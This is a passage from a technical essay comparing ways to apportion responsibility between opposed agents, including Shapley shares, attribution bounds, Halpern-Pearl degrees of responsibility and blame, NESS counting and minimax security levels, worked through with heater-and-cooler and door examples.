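They then average these shares, weighting each row by its probability given that the worker became ill. Smoking gets 51.77 per cent, asbestos 45.57 per cent, and background causes the remaining 2.66 per cent.

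The four risks don't fix the probability of every row. For example, the proportion of cases that needed both exposures could be anywhere from 67 to 79 per cent. But this uncertainty doesn't affect smoking's share. If the "either exposure" row is one percentage point more likely, so is the "both exposures" row, and each of the single-cause rows is one point less likely. Smoking's share gains half a point from each of the first two rows and loses one point from the row where smoking is the single cause, so it stays the same. It equals the average of smoking's effect with and without asbestos, divided by the risk with both exposures.

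The equal split is a choice, not something found in the data. A different rule, meant for cases where an employer's negligence seems worse than smoking, gives asbestos 56 to 57 per cent and smoking 40 to 41. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to experts in the field concerned.

The method doesn't extend well to opponents. It assumes that neither factor affects the other, which rules out a cooler that responds to a heater. It also assumes that neither factor ever prevents the outcome, which is what a blocker does. If we put the original door into the formula, the opener gets 175 per cent and the blocker −75 per cent, although the framework requires every share to be between 0 and 100 per cent. Luo and colleagues note that their results no longer apply directly when the second assumption is weakened.

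One possible repair treats the *lack* of a blocker as the second risk factor, since that never makes the door less likely to open. But when the blocker is present, this factor is absent and so gets no responsibility. If the draughty door opens with both people pushing, the opener gets (0.4 − 0.05)/0.4, or 87.5 per cent, the background gets the rest, and the blocker gets nothing, although it halved the chance of opening. If the door stays shut, the blocker gets 67 per cent and the opener nothing. The repaired shares never exceed 100 per cent, but the losing side always gets no share.

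## Averaging over the order in which agents join

In the 24-degree room, the heater adds 10 degrees if it starts while the cooler is off and 12 if the cooler is already running. The Shapley share, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the average of the two. Suppose the agents join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in coalition worth when it joins. An agent's Shapley share is its average credit over all the orders in which the agents could join. Two agents can join in only two orders:

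| Order | Heater's credit | Cooler's credit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater first | 30 − 20 = +10 | 24 − 30 = −6 | +4 |
| Cooler first | 24 − 12 = +12 | 12 − 20 = −8 | +4 |
| Average | +11 | −7 | +4 |

In either order, the credits add up to the full 4-degree change from 20 degrees to 24, so their averages do too. The but-for contributions added up to 6 because each was calculated as if that agent had joined last.

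With three or more agents, an agent's credit depends on which others have already joined, but not on the order in which they did so. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the usual formula. If there are n agents, the share of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [w(S together with i) − w(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of other agents, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. With two agents, it is always ½.

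Averaging also gives credit to redundant agents. Removing one agent at a time gave no credit to either of two blockers who could each hold the door shut alone. Suppose both are leaning on the door while the opener pushes. The three people can join in six orders, and the opener comes first in two of them. In those two, the opener raises the chance of the door opening from 0 to 1, and the next person to join lowers it back to 0. In the other four orders, the chance stays at 0. Averaged over all six orders, the opener gets +1/3 and each blocker gets −1/6.

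The number of coalitions doubles with each added agent. Twenty agents form more than a million, so *MACIE* estimates the shares from a random sample of coalitions.

The shares add up to w(everyone) − w(nobody), which may differ from an observed change over time. Suppose the room was at 20 degrees in the morning with both devices off and is at 24 in the afternoon with both on, but sunshine alone would have warmed it to 21. The devices then share only 3 of the 4 degrees. Sharma, Li and Jiao (2022) faced this problem in *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* when they explained sudden changes in the number of adverts that an advertising system matched to each search. They suggest comparing with a time when background conditions were similar, such as the same hour of the day or the same day of the week.

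### Why only one formula satisfies the axioms

The Shapley share is the only one that satisfies four axioms, which Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, call efficiency, symmetry, nullity and additivity. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the total, symmetry that equal agents get equal shares, and nullity that an agent that never makes a difference gets nothing. Additivity applies to outcomes that are themselves sums. For example, if a heater and a cooler affect two rooms, the heater's share of the summed temperature change must equal the sum of its shares in the two rooms.

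No other formula satisfies all four axioms, because together they determine each agent's share. Any set of coalition worths can be broken in exactly one way into pieces that each appear only when every member of a particular set of agents is present. The 24-degree room has three pieces: +10 whenever the heater is on, −8 whenever the cooler is on, and +2 only when both are on. By nullity, agents outside a piece's set get none of that piece. The members of the set are interchangeable, since the piece disappears if any of them is missing, so symmetry and efficiency divide it equally among them. The heater therefore gets all of the +10, the cooler gets all of the −8, and each gets half of the +2. By additivity, their shares are 10 + 1 = 11 and −8 + 1 = −7.

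The argument also holds when some pieces are negative, so it applies to opposed agents. With two agents, each agent's Shapley share is the effect it has when acting alone plus half the interaction effect.

| | Heater or opener | Cooler or blocker | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | +10 | −8 | +2 |
| Room, 24-degree variant | +11 | −7 | +4 |
| Room, tied variant | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Door | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.4 |

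At the door, the opener's effect alone is +1, the blocker's is 0 and the interaction effect is −0.6. Each gets half of the −0.6, so the opener loses 0.3 for having been blocked, and the blocker, who caused the reduction, gets credit for only half of it. Without the opener there would have been nothing to block, so the interaction needs both people, but it doesn't follow that they should share it equally. The equal split comes from the symmetry axiom, which ignores how the interaction arose. In the 24-degree room, the split would be the same whether the heater drained the cooler's power supply or the cooler was badly made.

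Averaging does not make percentages of the net change any more useful, since the heater gets 275 per cent and the cooler −175 per cent. No other weighting of the orders would help, because the heater adds at least 10 degrees in both. *MACIE* instead divides each share by the sum of the shares' absolute values, which keeps the signs and gives 61 per cent for the heater and −39 per cent for the cooler. If every share is zero, it assigns all the agents the same positive percentage, even if none of them had any effect.

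An agent can affect the outcome and still get a share of zero. Suppose the opener alone would certainly open the door, and a clumsy helper alone would open it with probability 0.6, but the helper gets in the opener's way, so the chance is only 0.4 when both are there. The helper raises the chance from 0 to 0.6 when joining first and lowers it from 1 to 0.4 when joining second. These changes average to zero, so the helper's share is zero.

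### Reporting a range instead of one number

Those who find the equal split arbitrary can leave the division open. Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, argues that when two causes jointly produce part of an effect, that part can reasonably be credited to either. Each cause should get the full effect it has alone, and the joint part can be divided in any way that gives each cause between none and all of it. The smallest and largest shares a cause can get this way are its attribution bounds.

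For the 24-degree room, the bounds are 10 to 12 degrees for the heater and −8 to −6 for the cooler. The two shares must add up to 4, so if the heater gets 12, the cooler gets −8. When neither device affects whether the other is running, the bounds are the agent's effect alone and its but-for contribution. The gap between them equals the size of the interaction effect, so in the original room, which has no interaction effect, they meet at +10 for the heater and −8 for the cooler. At the door they are wide, from 0.4 to 1 for the opener and from −0.6 to 0 for the blocker. Any nonzero share for the blocker must therefore be negative, but the bounds don't determine whether it should get one.

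Weitze also derives this set of divisions from four properties. The shares must add and scale along with the outcome. A cause with no effect must get no credit, and a cause that always helps (in a technical sense) must not get blame. A rule that credits one cause for setting off another must also charge it for preventing another. None of these properties requires treating the two causes equally, so they leave a range rather than one number.

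The bounds can be wide even without interaction, if one cause triggers the other. Suppose that, in the original room, the cooler's owner switched it on only because the heater was running. The heater's effect alone is still +10, but the 8 degrees of cooling depend on both agents, because the cooler produced them but would not have been on without the heater. The heater's share can therefore be anywhere from +2 to +10, and the cooler's from −8 to 0.

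Averaging over orders doesn't settle whether an agent's opponent should react when we remove the agent, so the Shapley share has two versions here. If the cooler stays on when we remove the heater, the shares are +10 and −8, as before. If the cooler turns off with the heater, removing the heater lowers the temperature by only 2 degrees, from 22 to 20. Averaging 2 and 10 gives the heater +6, and the cooler gets −4.

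Weitze applied the method to data from an experiment in Jamaica that gave growth-stunted toddlers extra nutrition, psychosocial stimulation, both or neither. Researchers measured the participants' earnings about two decades later. The estimated average combined effect on log earnings was 0.119. The share for stimulation was between 0.172 and 0.178, and the share for nutrition was between −0.060 and −0.053. None of these estimates was statistically significant, so nutrition's negative share may be due to chance. Still, one share was above the total and the other was below zero, as with a heater and a cooler, even though both treatments were meant to help. This pattern is therefore not evidence that two agents have opposed goals.

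In a second case, participants read a news story about either Latino or European immigrants, and researchers then measured their anxiety and their hostility to immigration. The story could affect hostility directly or by making people anxious. Its share of the combined effect of 0.451 standard deviations ranged from 0.037 to 0.156, depending on the rule used to divide that effect. The lower figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the upper one was, so a researcher could make the story look irrelevant or important by choosing a different rule.

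Weitze recommends such bounds for describing a situation, not for making decisions. Someone deciding whether to buy a heater should directly compare the temperatures each option would produce, since the best option may be clear even if the shares are not.

### What agents outside the coalition do

So far, agents outside the coalition have been switched off or away. Mu and Najib define a coalition's worth differently, as the lowest probability of the outcome that the outsiders could have brought about while the coalition's members acted as they did. For the cars at the snowy junction, this gave the worths 0.12, 0.6, 0.2 and 1, so car 1's Shapley share is

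½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64.

Car 2's is

½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

These add up to the 0.88 that there is to distribute.

Car 1 gets the larger share because braking would have stopped it with probability 0.8, compared with 0.4 for car 2. If car 2 had had perfect brakes, its share would have risen to 0.6 and car 1's would have fallen to 0.4, even though neither driver would have acted differently. Using the lowest probability suits an outcome that all the agents, looking back, would rather have avoided, as Mu and Najib assume. For a desirable outcome, they suggest using the highest probability instead.

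Opposed agents don't agree on which outcomes are desirable. If the opener and the blocker can each only act or stay away, the door gives three different answers:

| What outsiders do | Worth of neither | Worth of opener | Worth of blocker | Worth of both | Opener's share | Blocker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make opening as unlikely as possible | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Make opening as likely as possible | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 |
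| Stay away | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

In the first row, when only the opener is in the coalition, the blocker, as an outsider, leans on the door to make opening as unlikely as possible, so the chance that the door opens is 0.4. When only the blocker is in the coalition, the opener stays away to make opening unlikely, so the chance is 0. It is also 0 when both are outsiders. The opener therefore adds 0.4 whether it joins first or second, and the blocker adds nothing in either order.

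In the second row, the opener pushes and the blocker stays away while they are outside, so the door is certain to open if neither joins. The opener changes nothing by joining, because it would have pushed anyway. The blocker lowers the chance of the door opening by 0.6, whether it joins first or second.

In the third row, the opener adds 1 when it joins first and 0.4 when it joins second, an average of 0.7. The blocker adds 0 when it joins first and −0.6 when it joins second, an average of −0.3.

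The results differ because each convention compares what an agent did with a different alternative. With minimising outsiders, we compare the opener's pushing with staying away, but the blocker's leaning with leaning, so the blocker gets nothing. With maximising outsiders, we compare the opener's pushing with pushing, so the opener gets nothing. Only the third convention compares both people's actions with their absence. Other conventions are possible. If the blocker would otherwise have stood idly in the doorway, leaving a 0.7 chance of the door opening, the opener's share would be 0.55 and the blocker's −0.15.

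Minimising never gives a negative share, which is a more general drawback when agents are opposed. When an agent joins the coalition, its action becomes fixed, so the outsiders have fewer ways to lower the probability, and the lowest value they can reach rises or stays the same. For the same reason, maximising never gives a positive share, so neither convention can show that two agents pushed in opposite directions. If the blocker could also have used the chair, which left a 0.1 chance of the door opening, minimising would give the opener 0.25 and the blocker 0.15, as if both had helped to open the door.

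The responsibility each side gets also depends on which event we ask about. Minimising the chance that the door stays shut is the same as maximising the chance that it opens, so if we apply Mu and Najib's definition to the door staying shut, the blocker gets 0.6 and the opener gets 0. Each side gets all the responsibility for the event it wanted and none for the other. The two figures, 0.4 for the opener and 0.6 for the blocker, are only the sizes of the but-for contributions, though they look like a division of control. If the person's absence is kept as the reference case, switching to the opposite event only reverses the signs of the Shapley shares.

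Even with one agent, the alternative that minimises the probability of an event can differ from event to event. Suppose a driver took a route on which the car was certain to get either a dent or a scratch, with equal chances. A second route would have given an even chance of a dent and no chance of a scratch, and a third would have done the reverse. The driver's responsibility is ½ for the dent, because the third route would have ruled it out, and ½ for the scratch, because the second would have. But every route carried at least an even chance of damage, so the driver's responsibility for the car getting either one is also only ½. This is a counterexample to Mu and Najib's claim that the responsibilities for two events that can't both happen add up to the responsibility for either happening, provided that it was possible for neither to happen.

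Game theorists also have to make assumptions about outsiders. *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games* (2024) discusses two common ones, which typically correspond to a coalition choosing its actions before or after everyone else. If each choice leaves fewer options for the others, choosing first gives the coalition its optimistic worth and choosing last gives its pessimistic worth. But in the door example, a low chance of opening is pessimistic for the opener and optimistic for the blocker, so a rule that always takes the lowest value favours one side.

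One could let each outsider do what is best for itself. But if the opener and the blocker were already doing that, nothing changes when either of them becomes an outsider, and both shares are zero. (Measures of threat power avoid this by letting the members of a coalition choose new strategies too.)

### Contests with many moves

One may want to know which moves in a chess game or a negotiation mattered. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) treats each action in a recorded run as a separate player in the Shapley formula. The paper is about reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards that often arrive long after the actions that earned them.

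The effect of a set of actions is measured by replaying the run with those actions replaced by choices from a baseline policy. The agent's other actions stay the same until the replay reaches a state that differs from the original run, and from then on the agent chooses them anew using its usual policy. The replay also reuses the original run's chance events wherever the state and action are the same. The original reward minus the replayed reward is the effect of the replaced actions. Applying the Shapley formula to these differences gives a credit for each action, and the credits add up to the original reward minus the reward when every action comes from the baseline.

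Reusing chance events helps separate skill from luck. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a coin toss is worth 100 points and the agent's choice is worth 1. It is hard to judge the choice from the total reward, because the coin toss has a much larger effect. Comparing the two choices under the same coin toss gives the difference of exactly 1 point.

Li and colleagues tested whether these credits help a program learn. In one task, only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward, and the rewards were noisy. Their method found the best policy in every run, while two standard learning algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO, found it in about 58 per cent and 5 per cent of runs respectively.

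In a second task, the first action determined whether the last action or a coin toss decided the reward. The last action correctly received no credit when the coin toss decided it. Without added noise, several existing methods learned the task at least as well as the new method, but with moderate noise the new method outperformed all of them.

The third task required a chain of correct actions, each with a tempting shortcut that gave less than half as much reward. Every existing method failed once the chain reached 15 steps. The new method worked on longer chains, but only when it also trained mainly on past actions with large credits. It needed 16 replays for every run on this task, so although it learned from fewer runs, it did not reduce the total amount of simulation.

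As with difference utilities, the choice of baseline matters more for apportioning control than for training. Li and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the average direction of learning, but they found that it can completely change the credits. In their small grid world, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in 13 steps. Compared with random actions, nearly every step got a similar credit, because one mistake could ruin the whole sequence. When they switched to a baseline that walked towards the goal but ignored walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, since the baseline would have taken them too. The credit went to picking up the key, unlocking the door and the earlier steps that the baseline got wrong.

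Li and colleagues also say that any action with an effect on the outcome gets non-zero credit. The clumsy helper is a counterexample, because positive and negative effects can cancel in the average. This is especially likely to matter in a contest, where a move that helps against one reply may hurt against another.

All of these tests involve a single agent, but one can include an opponent's moves as further players. Suppose the opener unlocks the door, the blocker leans on it, and the opener then pushes. The door can open only if the opener both unlocks and pushes. If the opener does both, the door opens with probability 1 if the blocker doesn't lean and 0.4 if it does. Averaging over the six orders in which the moves can join gives 0.3 for unlocking, −0.2 for leaning and 0.3 for pushing. These add up to 0.4, the probability that the door opens when all three moves are made. The opener's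 two moves total 0.6, but the opener got 0.7 as a single player. The blocker's share has changed from −0.3 to −0.2. So the credits for an agent's moves don't generally add up to the share the agent gets as a single player.

As with removing an agent, replaying a real contest requires a model of the opponent and a decision about whether the opponent may choose a new rule. The method also assumes that chance events at different steps are independent, so it does not cover an opponent that secretly picked a plan at the start and followed it throughout.

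### Credit for options that nobody used

Doron-Arad and Mossel's main theorem concerns how credit affects people's choices. In their model, a creator can produce the same result in several ways, such as writing new software or building on somebody else's. These options draw on different people's work and may differ in their value to society. They ask whether a credit rule can ensure that the creator always does best by choosing the most valuable option.

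Suppose a creator can choose between two ways of producing an outcome. One is worth 0.01 and is entirely the creator's own work, while the other is worth 1 but is entirely due to somebody else. A rule based only on the way used gives the creator 0.01 for the first and nothing for the second, so the creator picks the first. To avoid this, a rule that satisfies nullity has to take the unused way into account. But Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that no rule can do that if it satisfies efficiency and a weaker form of additivity. The Shapley share satisfies both, so it can reward the creator for choosing the worse option.

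The theorem doesn't cover opposed agents, because it assumes that adding a player never lowers a coalition's worth and that credit is never negative. But a cooler lowers the temperature, and a blocker lowers the chance that the door opens. The theorem also takes as given the coalition worths for each way of producing the result. Those worths may depend on options that nobody used, as when Mu and Najib compare the crash with what would have happened if the drivers had braked.

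## Counting how far each agent is from being decisive

When two blockers lean on a door that either could hold shut alone, removing one leaves it shut. Besides averaging over orders, we can count how many other things would have to change before one blocker's leaning decided whether the door stayed shut. Here the count is one, because the other blocker would have to step away. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this count into a score, using a definition of causation that Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

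### Structural causal models and actual causes

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations, where each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. For the door, the variables could be whether the opener pushes, whether each blocker leans, and whether the door opens. The last variable's equation says the door opens if the opener pushes and neither blocker leans. To find what would have happened if the first blocker had not leaned, we set that blocker's variable to "does not lean", keep the other equations, and solve them again.

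The equations are deterministic, so any randomness has to go into the background conditions. In the original door example, with one blocker, the door opens with probability 0.4 when both people act. We can model this by supposing that the blocker's foot slips with probability 0.4 and that, when both act, the door opens only if the foot slips.

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) considers only models without feedback, where no two variables affect each other. A heater and a cooler that respond to each other fit only if each has a separate variable for each moment. Different models of the same events can also give different causes. Halpern sees this as an advantage, because people who disagree about a cause can then argue about which model describes the world better.

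The Halpern-Pearl definition picks out which events in a model were actual causes of an outcome. To test whether the first blocker's leaning caused the door to stay shut, we first check that both things happened. We then look for a change to the other variables, called a contingency, that makes the outcome depend on the leaning. Here, the contingency is that the second blocker steps away, so the door stays shut if the first one leans and opens otherwise. Finally, we check that the contingency doesn't change the outcome by itself. It doesn't, because the first blocker can hold the door alone.

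This last check must also hold when we reset any intermediate events to what actually happened. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so both throws count as causes in a model that includes only the throws. If the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle, we must consider the case where Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock still misses, as it actually did. The bottle then survives even though Billy threw, so his throw fails the check.

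The definition has been through several versions. The strictest, in Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), lets us hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. Under this version, neither blocker's leaning is a cause by itself, but the two together are a cause and each is "part of" it.

Two of Halpern's examples involve opponents. In one, an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The earlier versions count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, because it would have saved the victim if there had been poison. The 2015 version counts it only as part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint. In the other example, the assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Every version counts the antidote as a cause of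 survival, because they all allow us to hold the poison fixed while removing the antidote, even though there would have been no poison without the antidote. Halpern's remedy is to rule out contingencies that are less normal than what actually happened. We face the same problem when we remove a heater and have to decide whether the cooler keeps running.

### The degree of responsibility

An event that isn't a cause of the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0. A cause has a degree of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on it. Each of the two blockers therefore has a degree of responsibility of ½ for the door staying shut. Chockler and Halpern base this measure on the original version of the Halpern-Pearl definition of causation.

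The main example is an election with eleven voters. If Mr B beats Mr G by 11 to 0, five of Mr B's supporters would have to switch before any other supporter's vote became decisive, so each scores 1/6. If he wins 6 to 5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so each scores 1. Mr G's five voters score 0, because no change to the other votes could make Mr B's victory depend on a vote against him.

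| Result | Other votes that must change | Score of each winning voter | Sum of winning voters' scores | Score of each losing voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 | – |
| 9–2 | 3 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

The losers get nothing, even when they come within one vote of winning. Their opposition also raises the winners' scores. A supporter of Mr B who votes the same way in the first and last elections scores six times as much in the last, only because five other people voted against Mr B. This makes sense as a measure of how badly Mr B needed each supporter, but it is a perverse way to divide control between two sides, because stronger opposition gives the winning side more credit. The scores also aren't shares, because they don't add up to a fixed total.

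The score also ignores the size of each contribution. Chockler and Halpern imagine that one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can hold only 999. They say that each scores ½, but under their definition each scores 1, since removing either load would have prevented the collapse. To give the first person more responsibility, they suggest dividing an agent's weight by the sum of its own weight and the weights of the variables that must change. But nothing else has to change here, so both people still score 1.

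In a similar case from Halpern, one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one, and both support the same candidate. If the large voter could have split its votes, the small voter scores ½, because it would be decisive after a single change, the large voter splitting its votes 500–500. If the large voter had to cast all its votes together, the small voter scores 0. Halpern calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions alternatives, such as halving the score with each extra change.

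Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its average degree of responsibility over the situations that might be the real one. If only one member of a ten-person firing squad has a live bullet and nobody knows who, that person's degree of responsibility is 1, but everyone's degree of blame is 1/10. For someone who knows the odds at the original door, the opener's degree of blame is 0.4 for the door opening, and the blocker's is 0.6 for the door staying shut. Each agent's degree of blame is 0 for the event it was trying to prevent.

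### How the contrast picks the cause

A loser's score can depend on options it never used, because the definition lets us compare an action with any available alternative. Suppose the blocker leaned on the door, but its foot slipped and the door opened. If it could have kept the door shut by wedging a chair under the handle, it scores 1 for the door opening. If its only alternative was to walk away, it scores 0, because the door would have opened anyway.

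Adding a third candidate to an election can have a similar effect. Halpern credits Livengood with an example in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. If a candidate C also runs and gets no votes, the earlier versions of the definition count the votes for B as causes of A's victory, but the 2015 version does not. If eight of A's supporters had chosen C, A would have led C by 9 to 8, and one of B's supporters could have produced a tie by switching to C. Under the earlier versions, that voter's degree of responsibility for A's victory is therefore 1/9, slightly less than the 1/8 for each person who voted for A.

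Some philosophers respond by making the comparison part of the causal claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes versions that add an alternative to the cause, to the effect, or to both. In the version that adds both, which Weber and De Bal quote from Jonathan Schaffer, a cause c rather than C* causes an effect e rather than E*, where C* and E* are sets of alternatives. Leaning rather than using the chair caused the door to open, but leaning rather than walking away did not. Whether leaning "rather than doing something else" caused it has no clear answer, because "something else" includes both alternatives. *Causation and contrast classes* likewise concludes that causation is well defined only if all the alternatives in C*, or none of them, are suitably related to those in E*.

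In the original room, where both devices are on and the temperature is 22 degrees, which device is responsible depends on the temperature we compare 22 with. Without the heater the room would be at 12 degrees, and without the cooler it would be at 30, so the heater is responsible for the room being at 22 rather than 12, and the cooler for it being at 22 rather than 30.

| Fact about the room | Heater's score | Cooler's score |
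|---|---|---|
| It is above 20° | 1 | 0 |
| It is below 30° | 0 | 1 |
| It is at exactly 22° | 1 | 1 |
| It is above 10° | 0 | 0 |

All four facts are true of the same room at the same time, so asking which device is responsible for "the temperature" is incomplete until we say which other temperatures we are comparing it with.

None of these scores shows that the heater had a bigger effect than the cooler, but we can recover this by trying every threshold. The heater is responsible for the room being above any temperature from 12 to 22 degrees, a range of 10 degrees. The cooler is responsible for it being below any temperature from 22 to 30 degrees, a range of 8 degrees. These ranges equal the sizes of the but-for contributions, so they also count any interaction effect twice.

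### Counting the sets that need an action

Legal scholars use a related test of causation, the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which Richard Wright developed. An action passes if some set of things that actually happened was enough to produce the result and would not have been enough without that action. Mu and Najib build their definition of responsibility on this test. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gives conditions under which a version of the test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition of causation.

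The NESS test leads to a measure of degrees of causation. We count the sufficient sets in which each action is necessary, then divide each action's count by the total for all the actions. This measure generalises the Penrose–Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power.

Suppose three firms each dump a different toxin in a river, and any one toxin would have killed all the fish. Each toxin is necessary only in the set that contains it alone, so each firm gets 1/3. If the first firm takes over the third and dumps both toxins, counting by firm gives each remaining firm 1/2, even though the river receives the same toxins. The measure therefore counts each dumping as a separate action and adds up the results for each firm, which gives 2/3 and 1/3. This meets the earlier requirement that regrouping agents shouldn't change the division.

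Suppose the first toxin is lethal alone, but the second and third are lethal only together. The first firm still dumps toxins 1 and 3, and the second firm dumps toxin 2. Toxin 1 is necessary in three sufficient sets: alone, with toxin 2, and with toxin 3. Toxins 2 and 3 are each necessary in one, the set containing only those two. The first firm gets 4/5 and the second gets 1/5, although it could neither have killed the fish alone nor saved them.

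Lawyers usually require every member of the sufficient set to be necessary, but this gives strange results when we count sets. Suppose five voters all support a proposal, which passes if voter 1 supports it or at least three of the others do. Under the lawyers' requirement, voter 1 gets a share of 1/13 and the others get 3/13 each, although voter 1 can pass the proposal alone and it takes three of the others to do the same. If we instead count every sufficient set in which a voter's support is necessary, voter 1 gets 11/23 and the others get 3/23 each.

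The measure also handles differences in quantity by dividing the quantities into equal units and treating each unit as an action. In an example from Halpern, company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions, B is a cause only if A could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms. With units of 20 kilograms, the counting measure gives A 5/8 and B 3/8 whether or not A had that option.

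These are true shares, because they add up to 1. But the method for separate actions excludes preventive ones, such as pouring in an antidote, so it doesn't cover a company that nearly saved the fish. In the eleven-voter election, each winner gets 1/11 at 11 to 0 and 1/6 at 6 to 5. The losers again get nothing, however close the vote.

### Dividing blame within a group

In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern start with the example of a hundred fishermen who share a lake. The fish will die out if at least ten of the fishermen overfish. Each expects many others to overfish, so each thinks that holding back would make almost no difference. They all overfish and the fish die out. Each fisherman, judged individually, has almost no blame, although together they could have prevented the loss.

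Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with the blame of each group, which is

(reduction in the probability of the outcome) × (N − extra cost) / N.

The reduction is what the group could have achieved by co-ordinating, and the extra cost is what co-ordinating would have cost its members. The number N determines how much costs matter. If a group has several alternatives, its blame is the largest value any of them gives.

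The Shapley formula then divides the whole group's blame among its members. It is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity means that if an agent adds at least as much blame to every group in one situation as in another, its own blame must be at least as high in the first situation. If co-ordination costs nothing, each fisherman gets 1/100 of the blame. Chockler and Halpern's score would be 1/91, since 90 others would have to stop overfishing before one fisherman's choice was decisive.

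In another example, a committee of seven rejects a bill that everyone agrees should pass. Members could have pressured each other to vote for it. With one set of beliefs and costs, a member who voted against the bill has a degree of blame of 0.073. If the cost of changing her own vote were lower, this would rise to 0.120. A member with the original beliefs and costs who voted for the bill still has a degree of blame of 0.022, because she too could have pressured the others.

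For the door without costs, the method gives 0.4 for the opener and 0 for the blocker, or 0.25 and 0.15 if the blocker could have used the chair. Mu and Najib's rule that outsiders minimise the chance of the outcome gives the same figures. The blocker's 0.15 is blame for not opposing hard enough and doesn't measure its actual push.

Costs make the measure even less suitable for dividing control. If giving up a goal counts as a cost, the cost of staying away is higher for an opener that badly wants to get in. In the case without the chair, if this cost is half of N, the opener's blame falls from 0.4 to 0.2, although its push had the same effect on the door.

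### Whether these measures should track power

Chockler and Halpern write that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their score, which they didn't present as a share of power. They say their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and possible alternative actions. Halpern cites experiments in which people assigned responsibility roughly as the score does, though later work found that people also consider how many different changes would make an event decisive.

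This is a good defence of the losing voters' zero, because they didn't help cause Mr B's victory and it would be wrong to hold them partly responsible for it. The distinction between contribution and power also matters in the other direction. The second polluting firm contributed to killing the fish without having the power to kill or save them.

Choosing a different contrast can give the losers credit. When Mr B wins 6 to 5, we can ask who is responsible for his margin being less than three votes. Each losing voter scores 1, because the result would have been 7 to 4 if that voter had switched, while each winning voter scores 0. The losers are responsible for how narrow the victory was, just as the cooler is responsible for the room being below 30 degrees.

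But this doesn't show which side had more control. The winners score 1 for one fact and the losers score 1 for another, and the definitions give no way to weigh the two facts against each other. The defence therefore justifies the scores only if we don't use them to compare the two sides.

Counting how far each agent is from being decisive also helps less when the outcome has no margin. If the blocker's foot slips and the door opens, the blocker scores 0 for the opening, and there is no narrower result that could earn it credit. A blocker that would have held the door six times out of ten gets the same score as one that would have held it one time out of ten, because a score for this one opening leaves out what each could do.

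## Working out what each agent can secure against the other

We can start from the options each side has, rather than from one particular opening of the door. An agent's security level is the best result it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. To find it, we work out the worst result the opponent could cause for each of the agent's options, then take the best of these results.

Suppose each person at the original door can only act or stay away. The chance that the door opens is then:

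| | Blocker leans | Blocker stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Opener pushes | 0.4 | 1 |
| Opener stays away | 0 | 0 |

Pushing guarantees the opener at least a 0.4 chance that the door opens, so the opener's security level is 0.4. Leaning guarantees the blocker at least a 0.6 chance that the door stays shut, so the blocker's security level is 0.6. The two levels add up to 1, which is the total probability the agents are competing for, since the door must either open or stay shut.

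### Why the two guarantees add up

Security levels can't add up to more than the total, because both guarantees have to hold at once, but they can add up to less. Suppose a house has a front door and a back door. The opener tries one and the blocker guards one, and neither sees the other's choice. An unguarded door always opens, a guarded front door opens with probability 0.4, and a guarded back door never opens. If the opener settles on one door, the most it can guarantee is 0.4, by trying the front. If the blocker settles on one door, it guarantees nothing, because the opener might try the other. The two guarantees add up to 0.4, so neither agent secures the remaining 0.6.

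Randomising closes this gap. If the opener tries the front door with probability 0.625, its chance of getting in is 0.625 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.625 when the blocker guards the front, and 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.625 when the blocker guards the back. If the blocker guards the front with probability 0.625, the opener's chance is again 0.625 at either door. So the opener can guarantee a 0.625 chance of getting in, and the blocker can guarantee a 0.375 chance of keeping it out, which add up to 1.

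John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 extends this to every two-player game with a fixed total and finitely many options. As Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) state it in *Cooperative strategic games*, if the payoffs always add up to c, there is a number v such that one player can guarantee an average of at least v and the other at least c − v. They conclude that the two positions are worth exactly v and c − v, because each must be worth at least what its holder can guarantee and together they can't be worth more than c.

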